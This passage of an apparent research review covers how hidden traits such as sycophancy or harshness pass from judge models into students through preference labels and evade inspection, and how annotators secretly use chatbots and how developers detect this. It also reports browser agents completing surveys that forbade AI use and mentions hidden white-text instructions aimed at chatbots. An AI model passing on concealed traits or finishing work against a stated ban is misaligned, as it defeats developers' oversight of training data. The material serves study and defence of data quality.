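Kim and Choi use this to divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail. In emission, the animal affects the judge's scores, so that d reflects more than the quirks of one judge. Absorption requires most lists with a positive d to have a positive k as well, because otherwise the scores push the student in no consistent direction. In transfer, these pushes add up over 80 training steps while the student's lists keep changing. In the last stage, behaviour, the shifted probabilities change the student's answers.

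Kim and Choi tested all 48 combinations of two students, two sources of preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the student broke the format too often. They established transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so on average about one in twenty such positives should be false. All 17 went in the judge's direction, and in six the student wrote only numbers. Transfer may also have occurred in some of the remaining 29, but Kim and Choi didn't establish it.

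The shifts were small. In the 17 positive cases, the ratio between the two animals' probabilities differed between the twin students by about 2% to 18%. If the two names were the only possible answers and started out equally likely, the largest shift would separate the twins by about 4 percentage points. When Kim and Choi sampled real answers in twelve of the combinations, the answers seemed to change in two, but chance could explain both changes after correcting for the number of tests.

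The judges passed on scoring biases that had little to do with a love of animals. They favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name. When they scored numbers, they favoured larger or smaller ones depending on which animal the prompt named, regardless of its real size. Most of this bias remained when the prompt declared hatred of the animal. In six combinations that Kim and Choi retrained with different prompts, love transferred in five, hatred in three and a neutral mention in two. An incidental word in a judge's instructions could therefore matter as much as an attitude expressed in them.

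They also tested the cause directly. In two combinations, they split each score into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed, then trained on the average alone. The students changed as much as before overall, but the trait no longer transferred. This is unsurprising, because the twins received identical rewards and had no systematic reason to diverge, but it confirms that the trait had been carried by the judges' differences, which made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. Averaging is of little use as a remedy, because a developer would have to know the hidden trait to build the opposing judge.

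Changing the judge's model looks more practical. When Qwen judged the Llama student and Llama judged the Qwen student, Kim and Choi did not establish transfer in any of the 46 combinations. They also found none in 16 tests with judges of 8 billion parameters, half of which came from the student's own model family. These judges' scores still carried the preference, but it favoured different lists. The tests with the other family could have missed weak transfer, because they used only eight pairs of students per combination, while every positive result above used at least 16. But when all combinations were pooled, transfer was clearly weaker than with the student's own base model as judge.

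The final experiments tested manners instead of animals, using judges whose prompts expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive. They established transfer at the end of training in six of twelve combinations, four in the judge's direction and two against it. A harsh judge shifted the Qwen student's descriptions of itself towards harshness, but the choices implied by the student's probabilities moved in the judge's direction by at most one percentage point.

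### What reading the labels can miss

Cloud's team looked for the traits in their data by hand, asked language models to classify the data, and gave a model examples to learn from in its prompt. None of these methods worked reliably. Preference labels give an inspector even less evidence. In Magistrali's experiment a neutral model wrote every list, so a perfect filter on the text would remove nothing. The trait shows in the pattern of choices, and each choice looks arbitrary by itself.

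The data do contain the trait in a statistical sense. Hu and colleagues point out that if a prompt gave the teacher its trait, no other prompt makes the teacher's data more probable on average. Their method, SALVE, searches for a prompt that fits the data well and then has the model put that prompt into words. On number lists from teachers with four different favourite animals, 18 of 20 searches produced a prompt that named the right animal. A search in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples and suggested prompts never produced one that did. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers had changed the teacher's internal activations instead of its prompt.

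Another experiment used real preference data, with pairs that an earlier method had selected because they fitted a hidden instruction to be sycophantic. The pairs look unrelated to sycophancy, yet training on them made five different student models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the model that selected the pairs. So with varied natural text, using a judge from another model family may not prevent the trait from passing on. For almost every student model, at least one of SALVE's three searches revealed the trait, but others returned harmless chatter, such as a friend's message recommending a film, so a search that finds nothing suspicious would not show that a dataset is safe.

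The Nature paper suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from as well as how models behave. For labels, this would mean recording which model produced each one, what prompt it was given, and whether it shares a base model with the student. If an annotator has secretly used a chatbot, the developer has no such record.

### From planted traits to production training

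Researchers planted all these traits deliberately, and the students usually trained on a single narrow kind of data. Production datasets mix many sources, and the trait faded when Hu's team diluted the number lists with unrelated ones. Kim and Choi's judge rewarded text for being probable, whereas a production judge normally assesses quality. Both labelling studies also used small models. They show that hidden traits can pass through a judge's choices or scores, but they don't estimate how often or how strongly this happens in commercial training.

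These results are not very reassuring, because the condition that most favours transfer, a shared base model, is common in practice. DeepSeek's model grades its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 was both labeller and student in Anthropic's ethical-advice experiment. Commercial training can also run far longer than 80 steps.

In the nearest production case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to rewards for a playful "Nerdy" personality. The rewards applied only when that personality was switched on, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI warns that later training can spread such a habit further, especially if developers reuse the outputs as written answers or preference data. This wasn't subliminal learning, because the goblins appeared in the text. Counting a word was enough to track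 them, which wouldn't work for a slight lean towards harshness.

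## Field evidence that hired annotators use AI

Annotators who submit a chatbot's output as their own have little reason to admit it, so researchers have looked for evidence in the style of submitted text, in logged keystrokes and, most recently, in chatbot histories that workers agreed to share. Their estimates range from 1% to more than 80%, largely because they studied different tasks and sites, and some counted workers while others counted pieces of work.

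### Summaries of medical papers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of this AI use about six months after ChatGPT's release. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to condense abstracts from a medical journal to about 100 words, and paid a dollar for a task they expected to take four minutes. They received 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

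General-purpose detectors did badly on this kind of text. GPTZero caught only six of ten summaries that the team had produced with ChatGPT, so the researchers trained a classifier just for this task. Its human examples were the abstracts themselves and 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study. Its synthetic examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote when prompted with the workers' instructions. The classifier was right 97% of the time on abstracts it hadn't seen in training.

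The classifier gave 21 of the 46 new summaries at least a 50% chance of being synthetic, which produced the team's upper estimate of 46%. At a stricter cutoff of 98%, 15 summaries, or 33%, still qualified. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 33% estimate starts at 20%, and the interval for the 46% estimate ends at 61%.

Keystroke logs provided a partial check on the classifier. Workers pasted text into 41 of the summaries, but often only to rearrange parts of the abstract. Thirteen of the pasted summaries shared little text with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of these at the stricter cutoff. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers typed entirely. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still clear all five about one time in twenty.

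Veselovsky's team chose this task partly because it is laborious for people but easy for chatbots, and they caution that it's unclear whether the result extends to other tasks. Multiple-choice labelling is an obvious exception. Choosing between two short replies can take one click, so copying the prompt and both replies into a chatbot would save little effort. The annotator also writes no text, so a classifier couldn't detect AI use from writing style.

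### Survey answers before and after ChatGPT

Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, compared written answers from four surveys run in 2021 with answers from three run between July 2023 and June 2024. They asked several OpenAI models whether each answer was AI-generated. Hardly anyone could have used a chatbot in 2021, so the share of answers that a detector flagged in those surveys estimates its false-alarm rate, f. If the detector catches a share s of the real cases, the true share of AI-generated answers is

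$$p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

The table applies this formula to the averages for each period. The last column assumes the detector catches every real case (s = 1). If it misses some, the actual share would be higher.

| Detector | Flagged in 2021 | Flagged in 2023–24 | Implied true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 39% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 56% | 25% |
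| GPT-4 | 42% | 54% | 20% |

The detectors were less consistent than the last column makes them look. GPT-3.5 flagged 49% of the answers to a 2023 survey about energy, its highest rate for any survey. GPT-4 flagged 32% of the same answers, a lower rate than for any of the four surveys from before ChatGPT. False alarms evidently depend on a survey's topic and the length of its answers, so subtracting an average from other surveys can't reliably correct for them.

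The team also had models write answers to most of the surveys and searched the submissions for near-copies. A strict similarity threshold flagged less than 0.5% of answers from 2021 and 2% to 3% of the later ones. The method has few false alarms, but it misses anyone who edits the output or gets an unusual answer from the model, so these figures are closer to a minimum. Some cases were obvious without a detector, such as one participant's reply that began "I'd be glad to assist" and went on to ask what the question was.

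### The same survey on two sites

The rate of AI use can depend more on the recruitment site than on the task. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They flagged people who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, who pasted text at least once per open-ended question, or who said they had used AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval rates above 98% for their earlier work.

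The Prolific figure comes from only four people. The Mechanical Turk figure may not represent 41 separate people, because about 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or that one person was running several accounts.

Three leading chatbots answered the survey's multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the gap may partly reflect careless work on that site in general.

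### Chatbot histories matched to submissions

The best evidence so far comes from workers' ChatGPT histories rather than from guesses based on the submitted text. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them by time to the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in any exchange that took place during a submission. A human reader checked 100 submissions with such exchanges and agreed with the model on 88.

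ChatGPT had contributed to 7,100 submissions, or 1.0%, and the rate showed no clear trend over the three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, the 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, about 217 each, compared with about 7 each for the other 387. Even those 21 used ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their submissions.

These results partly contradict the idea that tasks answered with a click are safe from AI use. About 53% of the assisted submissions included help with an answer from a limited set, such as a choice, a rating or an exact number. In 55%, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. Preference labels are both subjective and chosen from a limited set. The figures show that some workers use a chatbot for questions of these kinds, but not how often.

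The 1% figure could be too high or too low for Prolific as a whole. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure. But three-quarters of them also used other chatbots more than once a month, and the researchers didn't see those conversations. The count also includes uses that studies allowed, because the researchers didn't know most studies' rules.

Self-reports seem to understate the number of workers who have ever used AI in a study. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. Sehgal and colleagues also tried an indirect method, in which people say how many statements on a list are true without saying which ones. Adding a statement about AI use raised the average count by 0.14, which implies that it was true of 14% of respondents. In a follow-up, 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those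 users had used it during a study, as in the matched records, the figure for all workers would be at least 43%. The people who shared their histories may have completed more studies than most, and so had more chances to use AI, but that may not fully explain such a large gap.

Researchers can encounter AI use often even if the rate per submission is low. If each submission has a 1% chance of involving AI, a study with 100 submissions has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers reported seeing answers written by a language model. These researchers volunteered for the survey, so they may have been unusually concerned about the problem, and they probably missed many cases. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had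 used AI to fill in parts of their own answers, which the survey didn't forbid.

This concentration matters more in labelling for AI developers than in research studies, because a study participant works for a few minutes, while a contractor may label for the same project for months. Suppose a developer hires 40 people, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, from a pool in which 5% are heavy users of chatbots. The chance of hiring at least one heavy user is 87%, and that person could supply thousands of labels.

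### Scale AI and Google

No comparable estimate exists for the contractors who label data for AI companies. Most public information about them comes from leaked documents and anonymous interviews.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta bought a 49% stake for $14 billion, previously helped train Google's models. Part of that work was a project called Bulba Experts, which Scale was supposed to staff with specialists in various fields. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a report by *Inc.* magazine, which obtained internal documents about the project. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with what the documents call spam, including "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes."

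The last item matters most for training. A developer who trained a model on GPT's reasoning would be teaching it from another company's model while believing the reasoning came from a specialist.

Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid, and that some Scale had removed came back using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former manager who approved contributors' work said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients required. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to the team at once.

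A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards caught spam before any work reached its clients. The internal documents are good evidence that contributors submitted model-written reasoning, since Scale had no obvious motive to invent the problem for its own staff. They don't show how much of the spam came from a model, and the 800 spammers may have included people who typed nonsense by hand. No one has shown publicly how much of the spam reached Google or entered a training run.

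### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

On 22 September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation based on internal documents and anonymous interviews with three contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than 10,000 contractors.

A week earlier, Cox (2026) described the work on one such project in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and rate and critique several replies. An annotator could use a chatbot to write the summary and critique, or to choose the ratings as well.

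Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." The documents prohibit contractors from using AI and instruct reviewers to watch for it.

One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I just needed a little boost and turned to AI to help me," the contractor said, adding that the work brought no joy or sense of contributing to society. The admission is stronger evidence than the letter, because problems with authenticity could also mean other kinds of misconduct.

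Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. This supports the contractors' account of the policy, but Mercor gave no figures, and "tons" in a workforce of thousands could mean 1% or 10%.

Even an exact count of dismissals wouldn't show how many contractors use AI. If a company dismissed 2% of its contractors for using AI, and was always right, the true share would be 4% if it caught half of the users and 40% if it caught one in twenty. The true share would be lower if some of the dismissed contractors had written everything themselves. One contractor said that colleagues often post examples in a work chat to ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. But people post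 examples that already look suspicious, so these are weak evidence about ordinary submissions.

### Why annotators turn to chatbots

When a job pays per task, saving time raises a worker's hourly income. Veselovsky's summarization task paid $1 per summary, or $15 an hour at four minutes each. A worker who used a chatbot to finish each one in a minute would earn $60 an hour, as long as there were enough tasks.

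Time limits can have a similar effect even when pay is hourly. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time said it was often too short for accurate work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the Scale-owned platform Outlier and its competitors, reports that platforms also reduce workers' pay for overtime.

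The work can be too hard as well as too rushed. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These workers may believe that a chatbot would judge an answer better than they would. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, usually unpaid. AWU-CWA is a union and TechEquity is an advocacy group, so their survey may have attracted unusually dissatisfied workers. Its findings also concern working conditions, not chatbot use.

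Workers may use AI more to save effort than to save time. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, though chance could explain the difference. The dismissed OpenAI contractor also mentioned needing help and finding the work joyless, rather than wanting to earn more per hour.

Better pay alone might not solve the problem. A couple of researchers who responded to Velutharambath and colleagues thought workers use AI less when the pay is fair and the task is meaningful. But in the records that Sehgal and colleagues matched, workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on studies with higher rewards and on studies that took longer. This doesn't show that higher pay encourages ChatGPT use, because these studies may have been harder, and consulting a chatbot may have lengthened some of them.

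The temptation to use AI also depends on what a worker risks. Researchers on Prolific approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions. Sixty of these submissions broke an explicit ban on AI and had a recorded payment decision, and the researchers paid for all 60. With only 60 cases, the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%, but the risk was clearly small.

A contractor has more to lose. At $15 an hour, saving ten minutes is worth $2.50 to someone who can fill the time with paid work. The median week in the survey of US data workers had 29 paid hours, so losing four weeks of work would cost $1,740. In purely financial terms, using a chatbot on one task is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below about 1 in 700. But if a dismissed worker can return under a new account after losing a single day's pay, about $87, it is worthwhile at any risk below about 1 in 35.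 The VPN loophole at Scale let individual spammers back in, so it may also have weakened the deterrent.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either rated replies at random or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage training. Random rating is quicker than consulting a chatbot and does more damage on questions with a right answer. Gilardi and colleagues found ChatGPT more accurate than ordinary crowdworkers at several labelling tasks, so an annotator who secretly uses a chatbot may improve the labels on those tasks.

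### From a share of labels to an effect on a model

On questions without a right answer, random clicks and chatbot labels distort a dataset in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but some annotators use a chatbot that always picks A and others click at random. The table shows the share of labels for A and, in brackets, the reward gap a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from those labels.

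| Share of labels that aren't human judgements | All from the chatbot | All random clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% (0.41) | 60.0% (0.41) |
| 1% | 60.4% (0.42) | 59.9% (0.40) |
| 10% | 64.0% (0.58) | 59.0% (0.36) |
| 46% | 78.4% (1.29) | 55.4% (0.22) |

If annotators submitted chatbot labels as their own at the rate on Prolific, the dataset would barely change. At Veselovsky's upper estimate, the learned gap would triple, and the minority who prefer B would seem about half as large as it is. A developer may notice and investigate random clicks because they lower agreement between annotators, but chatbot labels raise it.

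Simulations of research data also suggest that the damage depends on the task. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help on 10% of submissions reduced an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which AI help on 4.4% inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

No public study has measured how a deployed model is affected when annotators secretly use chatbots to do their work. A developer could test this by secretly assigning a known share of an annotation project to a chatbot, then training one model on the mixed labels and another on labels from supervised annotators. New people would then compare the two models' answers. Removing suspicious labels from existing data would be a poorer test, because labels from the annotators who best hide their chatbot use would remain in the supposedly clean set.

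## How developers forbid and detect AI use by annotators

A developer can train on AI feedback and still forbid its annotators to use a chatbot. The ban makes sense because the developer is paying for judgement it doesn't already have. An annotator's own choice adds information about what another person would prefer, but a label that a model computes from the item and past data does not. Mercor gave Cox a similar reason, saying that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement".

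At Lambert's prices, a label from an annotator who secretly consults a chatbot costs the developer at least a hundred times as much as one from its own judge model. The developer also can't tell which model a secret label came from, which matters because judge models tend to favour answers from related models, and hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base. If an annotator asks ChatGPT which of two ChatGPT replies is better, the dataset records ChatGPT's judgement of its own replies as a person's.

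Developers also forbid AI use to protect confidentiality. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, which apply to all of Scale AI's labelling platforms, forbid workers to share task instructions, screenshots or other project data with any third party. An annotator who pastes a task into a public chatbot breaks this rule even if they don't use the chatbot's answer. On Project Lily, the pasted text could be a real user's private conversation.

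Developers may also forbid AI use to avoid breaching AI providers' terms. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. If an annotator secretly used ChatGPT on a rival's project, the rival could end up training on text it had no permission to use. But neither Mercor's statement nor Outlier's guidelines mentions such terms, so this is probably not the main motive.

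### What the rules say

Outlier requires workers to complete tasks by themselves, without other people, bots, scripts or "third-party materials or tools", unless an administrator specifically requires them. The rule doesn't name chatbots but clearly covers them, and read literally, it also covers dictionaries. Workers who break the rules can lose access to tasks or to their accounts. Outlier also forbids multiple accounts and VPNs, which some spammers reportedly used to get back into Scale's projects after being removed.

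Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, dated May 2023, already required workers to complete all tasks by themselves. If this rule covered Bulba Experts, Scale's project for Google, it didn't stop contributors from submitting GPT-written reasoning.

The exception for required tools matters because a developer may want annotators to use a model. Skywork, for example, let its annotators consult chatbots, so it knew about the help and could test its effect.

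OpenAI's contractors work under stricter instructions. A document that Cox obtained bars reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, from using AI to review work or write comments. The ban extends to the writing assistant Grammarly and to AI translation. Reviewers also may not use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. The ban on Grammarly is hard on reviewers who write in a second language, but without it a reviewer could submit AI output as their own judgment of whether another contractor had used AI.

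The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the person they suspect, since this would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy is sensible, but it leaves an honest annotator with nothing specific to rebut. The *Community Guidelines* of Remotasks, another Scale platform, promise workers advance notice of account changes "when feasible" but allow immediate action over policy violations.

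On crowd-work sites, the researcher who posts a task often decides whether to allow AI, but the site limits how the researcher can respond to violations. Xu and Malkin note that Prolific handles reports of suspected AI use through its support portal and has complex rules about when a researcher may reject work. They think this protects participants but probably leads to under-reporting.

### Reading for signs of AI

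Cox reports that OpenAI's reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots, such as too many em dashes, and work submitted very quickly. Their instructions are to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue." This is good advice if the clues are wrong at random. Suppose a clue appears in 5% of an honest annotator's items and in half of a chatbot user's. A reviewer who acted on a single item would accuse one honest annotator in 20. Requiring the clue in at least five of 20 items would reduce that to about one in 400 and still catch more than 99% of chatbot users.

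But people write consistently. An honest annotator who likes em dashes will use them in all 20 items, so reading more of their work only makes the reviewer more confident in the wrong conclusion. The calculation also assumes that chatbot users use the chatbot for every item. The heaviest users in Sehgal's matched records used ChatGPT on only about 5.5% of their submissions. Twenty items from one of them would contain about one assisted item, so the pattern would look human.

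People have some skill at spotting AI-generated answers. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, two researchers rated how likely each participant was to have used a chatbot, and their ratings agreed reasonably well (alpha of 0.72). Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also pasted text suspiciously or admitted using AI. But the task may have been easy, because hardly any participants seemed to be trying to hide their AI use. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier experiment in which people identified generated text only slightly better than chance.

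Automatic text classifiers are less trusted. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, they lose accuracy on paraphrased text and on kinds of writing they weren't trained on. Of the 44 researchers in their survey who had noticed AI use, only five ran a classifier. One trained for a specific task can do better, as Veselovsky's did on summaries, but the developer needs examples of that task that people are known to have written themselves.

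Of the same 44 researchers, 28 also named unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. Yet the suspected chatbot users in the drone survey were, if anything, slower than everyone else. Flagging fast submissions catches people who paste an answer and leave, but it also catches honest workers who are quick and misses AI users who take time to edit the output.

Researchers act on these signs anyway. In Velutharambath's survey, 39% of researchers who had noticed AI use rejected the submissions, 39% blocked workers, and 16% withheld payment. Some of those workers had admitted using AI, but others lost money or access because their writing looked too fluent. Mercor gives no figure for how often it wrongly removes people.

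### Watching the work as it happens

Activity logs are more direct evidence of AI use than writing style. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, clicks, pasting and switches between browser tabs. A single copy or paste was weak evidence because 31% of participants had at least one, so their rules for flagging chatbot users required either a copy and a paste of at least ten words each, or repeated pasting. One participant's pasted text included "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's interface, which the participant deleted before submitting.

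Other signals were weaker. Suspected chatbot users averaged 72 mouse clicks, compared with 69 for everyone else. Frequent tab switching matched the researchers' own flags 80% of the time, only slightly better than the 77% that would have come from flagging nobody, since the researchers flagged only 46 of the 199 participants.

Rules against pasting are suited to written answers. An annotator who chooses between two replies can photograph the screen with a phone, read a chatbot's verdict and click on the reply it prefers. The log will show a pause followed by a click, as it would if the annotator had been thinking. To catch this, an employer would have to monitor the worker as well as the browser.

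Labelling companies already collect a lot of data about their workers. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over its treatment of freelancers on Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A Paris research collective found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to an outside company, and the complaints say these checks recur without explanation.

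According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. The article adds that regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

Stored recordings can also leak. Mercor faced at least seven class actions within weeks of a data breach at a third party, as Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. The plaintiffs also say that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, and no court has tested them yet. Monitoring reduces the privacy of every worker it covers, and most of them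 may never have used a chatbot for the job.

### Planted questions

A cheaper and less intrusive check is to plant questions that chatbots can answer but tend to answer in noticeably different ways from people. For example, Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with and what shape a red ball is.

| Answer | Suspected chatbot users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner with a scientist or technologist | 35% | 0.7% |
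| Dinner with a performer | 2% | 19% |
| More than one word about the ball | 41% | 6% |

Suspected AI users chose Alan Turing six times and Leonardo da Vinci five times. Others more often chose a relative, a friend or someone like Taylor Swift.

How much a scientist should count against somebody depends on how common chatbot use is. Suppose 10,000 people take the survey and 1% of them use a chatbot. About 35 of the 100 users would name a scientist, but so would about 65 of the 9,900 others, so an accusation based on this answer would be wrong nearly two times in three. If 84% used a chatbot, as Xu and Malkin estimated for Mechanical Turk, about 2,900 users would name a scientist and only ten or so others would. The same answer is close to proof on one site and weak evidence on the other. (Even these figures rest on a single non-user who named a scientist, and most of the suspected users came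 from Mechanical Turk.)

Some researchers hide instructions in a task, for instance in white text on a white background, so that only a chatbot will read and follow them. Xu and Malkin mention reports that this works but didn't test it.

They did test browser agents, which can fill in a whole survey without the user copying anything. In February 2026 they had agents from three companies attempt the drone survey 270 times. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed many of the ordinary surveys but refused all 30 times when the survey asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 such surveys, each time selecting the option saying it couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't use AI. When the survey asked about AI use, the agents nearly always disclosed it. Telling them to avoid detection made them finish fewer surveys. A written ban can therefore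 stop the software even when the worker ignores it, at least with the versions and short prompts tested. A more careful prompt might have led the agents to complete more surveys.

### A trial of prevention

Preventing annotators from using AI would avoid the need to accuse them of it. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2025, reports the largest trial of prevention methods. The researchers asked 720 crowdworkers to summarise scientific abstracts and randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of three requests and three task setups. Workers got no request about AI, an indirect request to write "in your own words", or a direct request not to use a language model. They worked with ordinary text, with text shown as an image, or with copying and pasting disabled.

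A classifier estimated AI use at 27.6% in the group with no restrictions and 15.9% in the group that was asked directly not to use AI and saw the text as an image. Each group had only about 80 people, so this comparison is fairly uncertain. But an analysis of all nine groups found significant reductions from asking directly, showing the text as an image, and blocking pasting. Asking indirectly lowered use by only about 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

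The measures had side effects. Workers who were asked directly not to use AI kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords, possibly because they avoided copying phrases that might look AI-generated. Blocking paste also removed one of the best clues to who was still using a chatbot. Asking workers afterwards was not a reliable substitute, since only 11 of the 31 whom strict rules identified as users admitted it.

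Blocking paste had a bigger drawback in Xu and Malkin's study on Mechanical Turk, where 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Another 14% left no keystroke record, which suggests that they had switched off the script that did the blocking. The block probably did reduce AI use, since an estimated 27.5% or more of participants still used AI with it, compared with 84% without it. On Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none with a polite request and a promise not to use AI, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

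These results are only a rough guide for a labelling company. Showing a task as an image was an obstacle to AI use in 2023, when few chatbots could read images, but it is hardly one now. A block on pasting doesn't prevent AI use when annotators label by clicking.

### Labels that contain no text

Companies have long checked annotators' labels by comparing them with an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works poorly for preferences, because two careful people can legitimately disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more popular answer in every pair. A careful annotator then agrees with an expert 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who flips a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Telling the careful annotator from the coin-flipper, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, takes about 420 checked pairs.

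Liu's team instead proposes checking whether annotators make the same choice when they see the same pair again. If careful annotators do so 90% of the time, about 13 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them from people who answer at random. That is far fewer pairs than the comparison with an expert needs, but neither check would catch a chatbot user. In Gilardi's study, ChatGPT gave the same label twice on more than 90% of texts. And if a chatbot always picks the popular answer, it will agree with the expert 70% of the time, so its user will look better than an honest annotator.

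*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a score that gives workers credit only for agreement with each other that a model's labels can't explain.

1. The requester (the developer or researcher who commissioned the labels) has a model label the items, and sorts them into those the model labels yes and those it labels no.
2. For each item that a worker labelled, the requester picks another worker who labelled the same item, and adds a point if the two labels match.
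3. The requester then picks a different item from the same group that the second worker also labelled. If the first worker's original label matches the second worker's label on this other item, the requester subtracts a point.
4. The requester averages the results within each group, then combines the two averages according to how common each group is.

Within a group, then, the expected score is

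$$P(\text{match on the same item}) - P(\text{match across different items})$$

The subtraction removes agreement that comes only from both workers often answering yes. With more than two labels, the requester first estimates which pairs of labels occur together more often than they would by chance, and counts those pairs as matches.

Suppose honest workers each say yes to 70% of the items that the model labels yes, and two honest workers match on the same item 70% of the time. By the same calculation as before, they match across different items 58% of the time, so an honest worker scores 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. A worker who copies the model says yes to all of these items, so they match an honest peer 70% of the time on both the same item and different items, and score zero. The table adds less simple cases, always with an honest worker as the peer.

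| Worker | Match, same item | Match, different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 58% | 0.12 |
| Copies the requester's model | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Honest on half the items, copies on the rest | 70% | 64% | 0.06 |
| Asks the same model again and copies that | 72% | 66% | 0.06 |
| Careful, but with tastes unrelated to the peer's | 58% | 58% | 0 |

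Scoring workers by simple agreement on the same item would give the honest worker and the copier the same score, 70%. If a fifth of the workforce copied, the copiers would score higher than the honest workers because they always match one another.

The fifth row shows why real copiers don't score exactly zero. A chatbot's answers vary, so the worker's copy won't always match the requester's. In the example, the second answer is no for 10% of the items, all borderline ones to which only 40% of people say yes. The copier then appears to share some of the honest workers' judgement. Zhang's team found this leftover correlation in its tests, and it was larger when the worker and the requester used different models.

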